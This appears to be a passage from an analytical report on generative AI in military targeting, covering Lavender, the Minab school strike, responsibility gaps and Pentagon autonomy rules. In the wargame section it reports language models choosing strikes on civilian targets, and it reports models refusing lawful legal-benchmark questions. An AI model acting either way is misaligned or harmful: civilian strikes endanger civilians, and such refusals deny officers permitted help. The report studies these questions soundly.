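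Israel's Lavender program often comes up in the same debate, although nobody has shown that it contains a generative model. In April 2024, Israeli journalists who had interviewed six intelligence officers reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, which is a form of classification. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew about 10% of its results were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, repeats the report that operators approved targets in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

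### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that the strike killed at least 168 children. Members of Congress asked whether AI was partly to blame.

On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, which attributed the strike to a targeting mistake by American forces. The forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Sources gave similar accounts to Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post. The Post's article, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error in the target list.

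The military could have discovered the mistake. Semafor reports that information about the school was public, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

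In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. If the sources are right, the software flagged the problem and officials overrode it. At the time, campaigners were still calling on the US government to release its findings.

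None of these findings shows that AI played a part. Semafor's sources blame people. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role. Lyngaas wrote in May that it was still unclear whether AI had contributed at all. Maven was used in the wider campaign, but that does not show which tools were used for this target.

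The strike is still relevant to language models because it shows what human review can miss. A model that drafted a target file from the same outdated entry would probably have repeated the error, and a reviewer relying on the same entry could not have corrected it. A program that compared the entry with recent images might have detected the new walls.

### Experiments with simulated wars

Since armies do not publish error rates, researchers have tested language models in invented conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models in an air war in which one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, including diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets such as an airbase, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee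 camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
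| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | about 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | about 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama attacked civilian targets in significantly more of its simulations than GPT-4o or Gemini did. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. Attacks on civilian targets varied little by region.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a harm score, the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks on similar places. The scores range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The models chose targets with higher harm scores as the war went on, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

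The first column of the table looks worse than the second. In each simulation, six countries can take three actions in each of 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. A model choosing at random would attack about 42 civilian targets, while Llama averaged 3.47, or about 1.4% of the possible actions. The attacks were also concentrated in certain simulations. Gemini made all of its roughly 27 attacks on civilian targets in about five of its 30 simulations, an average of more than five in each. A model that seems safe in most simulations can therefore attack civilian targets repeatedly in a few.

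The design probably encouraged violence. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have made the models more aggressive. The models also played countries with assigned characters, some of them hostile to the existing order, so some attacks on civilians may have been role-play rather than advice a model would give to an officer. There were also no human players to compare the models with.

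*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a different kind of test, which measures whether models know the rules. It has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. In one question, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may proceed only if this harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

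The models scored between 81.1% and 95.4%, while guessing would have produced about 33%. The two models that tied for first place each got roughly 24 questions wrong. One of them, GPT-4o from 2024, scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 Mini, so the test may not distinguish well between capable models. The test also includes questions unrelated to targeting, such as one about an officer's financial disclosure.

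Some models refused to answer a few lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. Johns and colleagues count these refusals as failures. A refusal can delay an officer, but the officer can see it and may not notice a confident wrong answer.

These experiments can show that a model sometimes does something unacceptable, but not how often it would do so at a headquarters. In Drinkall's simulations, the menu labelled every target correctly, so a model that attacked a hospital had been told the target was a hospital. At Minab, the military did not realise that it was attacking a school. A model could do well in both experiments and still approve a strike on that school, because its legal assessment would be based on a false description of the target.

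The tested models are also out of date, and armies may not use the public versions. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, for example, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for military planning. A more informative test would be to give officers old target files for which investigators have since established the truth, let half the officers use a current model, and count the wrong targets each group approves.

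### Is a recommendation safer than an autonomous weapon?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable to recommend targets. The model in the warehouse case makes the same mistake whether its output goes to a missile or to an officer, and involving the officer helps only if he or she catches the mistake. Officers often have little time, cannot see how the model reached its result and may trust it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. On this view, Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons should also have covered target recommendations, for which the military was reportedly using Claude.

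The usual reply is that a person can check a recommendation before anyone is hurt. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), retired general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, recalls that much of the information analysts had used to go unused because there were too few of them. A model could save lives if it found in that information that a school had opened on the site of a barracks.

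Both sides can agree on the arithmetic. Suppose a model makes N recommendations a day, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers miss a share m of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets they approve each day is then

N × e × m

The residual error rate, e × m, is the share of outputs that are wrong and still take effect after human review. If a model makes 100 recommendations a day, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers miss one wrong recommendation in ten, the army approves a wrong target every two days. If the model makes 500 recommendations a day, still 5% of them wrong, and the same reviewers, with a fifth of the time for each, miss three in ten, the army approves 7.5 wrong targets a day. An autonomous weapon would have no reviewers, so m would be 1 and all 25 wrong recommendations a day would take effect.

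Human review therefore makes a difference, but how much depends on m, which no army has published. An army could keep m low by hiring more reviewers. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 targets require about 104. This would reduce the time and labour that the software was supposed to save.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the model. An officer needs to see the informant's original report, not just the target file, to correct the summary. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reviewer has no reason to look for an aid organisation that the file does not mention. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio,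 2026).

Khlaaf's argument goes too far if it rules out every unreliable source. Armies have long used informants who are often wrong, treating their tips as reasons to investigate further. They could treat a model's suggestions the same way. The argument is much stronger where officers treat the output as established fact, or where they receive too much of it to check.

One compromise, proposed in the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, is to give AI more freedom in collecting and classifying intelligence but require immediate human evaluation when the military designates or attacks a target. This would have people evaluate the most serious decisions. However, the warehouse error arose in an intelligence summary, a step where the proposal would give the model more freedom.

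### AI that starts actions

The reply to Khlaaf assumes that a person approves each target before anything happens. On June 25, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the general guidance that commanders follow, in a way that might weaken this assumption. The Pentagon approved the new doctrine in April but has not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the new doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human operator starts each action, with possible future systems in which AI could start certain steps under human supervision.

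Wondrasek quotes the phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human no longer always pulls the trigger. The quoted words don't support that conclusion, because they describe a possible development and "actions" need not mean attacks. The doctrine reportedly also contains a warning against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) includes a further passage about fast wars that may require fully autonomous systems, but it is a summary by Russian state media and deserves caution.

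A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still control every engagement. That statement concerns present tools, while the disputed passage concerns future ones, so both can be accurate. Monitoring would put the human on the loop rather than in the loop. According to Breaking Defense (2026), there is no clear standard for how much human involvement is enough.

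The software's effect depends heavily on which actions it may start. If it could send a drone to photograph a building because the target file is four years old, it might prevent a strike like the one at Minab. If it could assign a missile to the building and give an officer one minute to object, the attack would go ahead whenever the officer was busy.

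## Who is responsible when a machine's error kills

Suppose the officer with one minute to object is busy, and the missile hits a family's home. The officer did not choose the house, the commander had never heard of it, and the engineers who built the model cannot explain why it recommended that address. All of them contributed to the deaths, but each has an excuse. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be blamed for a harm because no one could control or foresee the machine's behaviour. Fear of such gaps is one of the main reasons for wanting a named person to approve what a machine does.

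### Where the idea comes from

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer hands over control of a product by making clear what the product will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles do not normally explode.

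This principle does not work for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so. The programmer used a suitable method and implemented it correctly, and the vehicle gathered the misleading experience only after it landed. In another example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve on average, but could not have foreseen this wait.

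According to Matthias, publishing an error rate does not settle who is responsible for a particular error, because the rate does not guarantee that the error won't happen. This is true even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly.

Language models fit this account only partly. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so a targeting model would not normally learn on the battlefield as the Mars vehicle does on Mars. But Matthias's argument also rests on the fact that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, which is as true of today's language models as of the much smaller networks of 2004.

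### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

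Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility, he writes, treats them "like vermin". He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but argues that using a weapon is unethical if it typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

The programmers have two possible excuses. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever uses it anyway takes on responsibility. And if the weapon learns, it can make choices that its programmers could not predict or control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

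The commander seems a better candidate, but blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more independent. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that existing autonomous weapons are similar. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them.

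The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible means that punishment would be appropriate, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft, but it is hard to imagine the aircraft suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole difficulty the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If a machine could suffer as people do, its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would undermine armies' reason for wanting robots, that fewer soldiers die.

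In a less futuristic case, an army's tests show that a model for recommending targets is wrong 5% of the time. A commander who knows this approves a recommendation, and the target turns out to be a family's home. By Sparrow's reasoning, there is no gap in responsibility, because the developer disclosed the limitation and the commander accepted the risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire.

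However, the comparison with artillery has a weakness. Gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, so they can keep their fire away from a village. A commander who knows only that a model has a 5% error rate cannot tell whether the errors are random or whether the model classifies every house with many active phones as a headquarters.

Sparrow also considered requiring a human to approve each attack. This would avoid the problem for a while, but fast combat and vulnerable radio links would pressure armies to drop the requirement. Even with human approval, a fighter pilot may decide whether to fire but rely on software to label other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. Officers who rely on a language model's summary are in much the same position.

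### What the law requires

Criminal liability depends heavily on what the commander knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to kill civilians, or know that their deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who believes that a house contains fighters, and has a 95% chance of being right, meets neither condition. An honest mistake about who is inside can be a defence even if it was careless.

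Responsibility is less clear for a whole campaign. If each approval has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 51% after 14 approvals and 99.4% after 100, so the commander knows some strike will almost certainly hit the wrong people. But prosecutors charge particular attacks, and each one was probably correct when the commander approved it.

Some courts have applied a lower standard. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, a commander who skipped an easy check might be guilty. The law of war sets no permissible error rate, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The commander's responsibility therefore depends less on the 5% error rate than on what the commander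 could have done about it.

Command responsibility is a separate rule that makes commanders liable for crimes committed by their forces if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime, so it is not enough that this commander knew about the 5%. Software cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who passes on a false address in good faith has not committed one. The rule would apply if analysts knowingly approved false recommendations and the commander ignored complaints about it.

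The same difficulty arises without AI. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and if they break the law of war it owes compensation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In the case of the family's home, the state's liability would depend on whether the army took all feasible precautions, such as comparing the address with recent images. Human Rights Watch could criticise the strike on the Minab school on this basis without identifying a guilty officer.

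If the army took every feasible precaution, the strike may not have broken any rule, and the family would then have no claim under the law of war. Even families with a good claim usually depend on their own government to pursue it. After Kunduz, the United States made sympathy payments of $6,000 for each person killed, without accepting legal liability.

### Is the gap real?

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, argues that his argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One version of the objection is that if the weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it.

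The example of child soldiers in Sparrow's paper suggests a possible answer. Children make decisions, and an officer who sends them into battle does not fully control what they do, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility. Something can therefore act independently without being responsible for its actions, and Sparrow expects this to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future.

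But the example also suggests how to close the gap. Using children under 15 to fight is itself a war crime, so the law can punish the adults who send them, whatever the children then do. Armies could similarly hold an officer responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable weapon in a certain place, rather than for each target it selected.

Another reply is that any complex weapon can cause deaths for which no single person is to blame, as the attack in Kunduz shows. Sparrow's premise allows for this, since it applies only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. Whether a generative model is one of them depends partly on how an army uses it. If the army records what information the model received, what it recommended and what the approving officer saw, investigators can often find out who was careless. If officers have to approve hundreds of recommendations a day, they may have no chance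 to be careful, and the responsibility moves to whoever set that pace.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what the machines will do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person has agreed to it. A general who accepted it would also have a strong reason to find out what kinds of error make up the 5%.

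Having generals sign a promise to take the blame for a machine's errors is better suited to resignations and disciplinary penalties than to prison sentences. Criminal courts convict people for what they did and knew, and such a promise does not substitute for criminal intent. The arrangement would also fail if generals could delegate the signing to someone more junior.

### Meaningful human control

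Armies could also try to prevent gaps by designing systems so that somebody is responsible from the start. In treaty talks on autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

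Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to spare children, the system must behave differently when children are present, in a wide range of circumstances. Good test results do not prove that it will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

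Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and realises that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The choice that makes this person responsible may come long before the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for having decided to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks, but consider its use the military's business. The commanders accept responsibility for using it, but overestimate its accuracy. Nobody meets the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone acted in good faith.

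On this theory, a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little control over what happens. The theory also leaves open that a weapon could be under meaningful control without anyone approving each attack, if a commander understood it well and used it only where it would behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do this now. Commanders would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon performs near civilians, whether they could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

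An attack can be unlawful even when a human controls the weapon. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage, the weapon is under meaningful human control, but the commander is still guilty.

The commander whose model has a 5% error rate may fail both conditions. If the model recommends houses because many phones are active in them, it tracks phones rather than fighters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can make some errors and still track the right reasons, but they do not say how many. The commander may also fail the tracing condition, because knowing how often the model is wrong does not tell them when it is wrong. The developers of a generative model may not know when it is wrong either.

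A strict reading of the tracing condition would exclude generative models from targeting, because nobody understands them well enough. On a more lenient reading, a commander who knows that a model errs unpredictably knows enough to be responsible for relying on it. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that supports this reading, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. The lenient reading makes it easier to find a responsible person but does not make the strikes more accurate.

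### The moral crumple zone

The wrong person can also be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the nearest human may take the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology, which appears to have worked properly.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

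The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The manufacturer took the blame, not the operators. The error came to light slowly, and the operators' only sign of it was patients' complaints of pain. Elish expects misplaced blame mainly right after highly publicised accidents.

One such accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. A Volvo fitted with experimental Uber driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software detected objects, classified them and predicted their paths in separate stages, and it did not use a generative model. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle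 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other". |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a crash was imminent and suppressed braking for one second. |
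| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer, at 39 mph. |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored Herzberg's earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During that second they relied on the driver, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When the alarm sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

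Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

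Uber had earlier stopped putting a second person in its test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings of its drivers. It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking switched on and varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, when a British research centre tested a real car with a dummy, the car either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

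Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Elish records that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

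The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have braked at any time, so she had more control than the metaphor suggests, and watching television was a serious failure. But her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility. The company's managers and engineers disabled one braking system, delayed the other and left a single person to watch for rare failures, a task people do badly. Convicting an attentive driver for not reacting within 0.2 seconds of the alarm would be a clearer example.

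Officers who sign off on targets could face something similar. A signature makes an officer easy to identify, but more senior people decide how many recommendations the officer must check and how much time to allow for each.

### Who pays

Civil law can compensate victims without finding anyone guilty. Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The victim has to prove the defect and show that it caused the injury, which is difficult when even the model's developers cannot fully explain it. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

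A new European Union directive settles that question for products, expressly including software and AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise later from updates or continued learning, while the product remains under their control. This removes much of the excuse that Matthias gave the lift manufacturer, although the directive covers injuries and damaged property, not the missed business meeting in his example. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely.

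These rules help the victims of cars much more than the victims of weapons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned because he could not open the escape hatch underwater. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

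The developer of a generative model might struggle to show that anyone had precisely specified the model's behaviour, but telling the army about the 5% error rate would help its defence, much as it does in Sparrow's argument. A suit against the army would probably fail, because US law bars claims against the government over wartime combat activities. A family whose home was among the 5% could therefore have nobody to sue.

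## Where military rules require a human decision

Families who cannot sue anyone after a wrong strike must rely on the rules that apply before it. The main rule for American weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The policy does not require a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does.

### The categories in Directive 3000.09

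Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the individual targets or the specific group of targets. The weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Even a homing missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew fires it so that its seeker is likely to detect only the chosen target when it switches on.

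A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised".

The definition of a specific group covers a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model of tank. An operator who tells a drone to destroy any T-72 it finds has therefore not selected a target, so the drone would need approval as an autonomous weapon. The definition leaves open what a swarm may do if a formation scatters before the drones arrive, because each tank still belonged to the group that the operator chose.

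The directive does not mention generative models, but some of its general requirements would be hard for them to meet. Weapons must use "appropriate" technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses. A language model that accepts any instruction has no well-defined use until a developer restricts it. But officials decide what is appropriate, so these clauses do not ban generative models.

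The directive also sets no failure rate, whereas civil aviation starts from a published one. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the department says does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The department makes one of its under secretaries responsible for overseeing minimum reliability thresholds.

### Judgment without approval of each strike

The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

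Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to search 25 square kilometres of desert for enemy radars for half an hour. The officer has studied recent images, has seen no civilians there, and knows from tests that the drone attacks only things that emit a certain radar signal. Even if the drone destroys a radar that nobody on the officer's side has seen, the officer has still exercised judgment. If the officer sent a drone to search a town for military trucks, that one decision would probably not be enough, because the officer could not know which trucks the drone would find or who would be near them.

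The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This flexibility also makes the rule hard to break, because an investigator who suspects that an officer used too little judgment has no minimum standard to measure against.

A fixed rule requiring a separate approval for each target would also have problems. It would ban the automatic defences that warships have carried for decades, and an officer could comply with it by approving targets without reviewing them.

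For many weapons, the directive in effect requires a human decision about each target. If the department has accepted a weapon only as semi-autonomous, commanders need further approval before letting it select targets by itself. Developers have a reason to leave target selection to a person, because doing so spares them a review by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

### Senior review and its exemptions

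Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

During the first review, the officials check whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. During the second review, they check whether realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures, have confirmed that the weapon meets these requirements. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine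 the weapon during both reviews.

The Department of Defense exempts several groups of weapons from this procedure.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile | The operator | None |
| Operator-supervised, protecting bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment only | The weapon | None |
| Operator-supervised, protecting drones and other uncrewed vehicles, by engaging equipment only | The weapon | None |
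| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical means such as jamming, against equipment only | The weapon | None |
| Other autonomous weapons, including any that target people | The weapon | Before development and before service |

An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside the original approval. This could become a serious burden for a weapon containing a generative model, because AI companies release new versions every few months. Each new version may behave differently in ways nobody intended, and officials would have to decide whether the difference was substantial.

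The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure for urgent military need. Outsiders cannot tell how often anyone has used the procedure or the waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When it asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret. Congress has since required the department to report annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

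Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 version made a vague review process usable without adding major new limits. That version covers only weapons, so targeting software such as Maven seems to need no senior review.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary until September 3 (90 days) to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. However, the secretary could change the directive without immediately making the change public, because the law only requires an explanation to the defense committees of Congress within 30 days.

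NSPM-11 contains no instruction about human judgment in the use of force. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, so the new directive could meet this requirement without requiring a person to approve individual attacks. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties.

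The memorandum leaves unclear how strict the new version will be. Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which suggests shorter reviews. But he also orders rigorous testing and a plan for a national-security AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Cummings has called for such ranges.

Just Security recommends smaller changes, asking the Pentagon to explain how closely an operator must define a group of targets and how it classifies AI agents that propose attacks to commanders. The second point matters more for generative models, because in future a network of linked programs may choose the target, with the weapon only carrying out the attack. A definition that covers only the weapon would then leave out the software that made the choice.

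The Pentagon is reorganising to use more drones. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is expected, according to the memo, to delegate powers he already has. The command may therefore start work before anyone outside the government has seen the new rules for its weapons.

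### What the defence bill would add

Congress could make some of these decisions by law instead of leaving them to the Pentagon. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the section as largely endorsing the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons while emphasising human responsibility.

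The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out more of what it requires. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack, and would need a fail-safe way of returning to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, a record investigators would need after a wrong strike.

The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had promoted this provision, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Like the directive, the provision leaves open whether a person must approve each strike, so a weapon that attacks by itself while an operator watches could comply.

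It is less clear whether a drone could comply if jamming cuts it off from its operator. The drone would have to stop attacking when it lost contact if supervision must be possible throughout the flight, but it could continue if the design only has to allow supervision when the radio works. The 2023 directive has no general requirement that an operator be able to intervene after activation.

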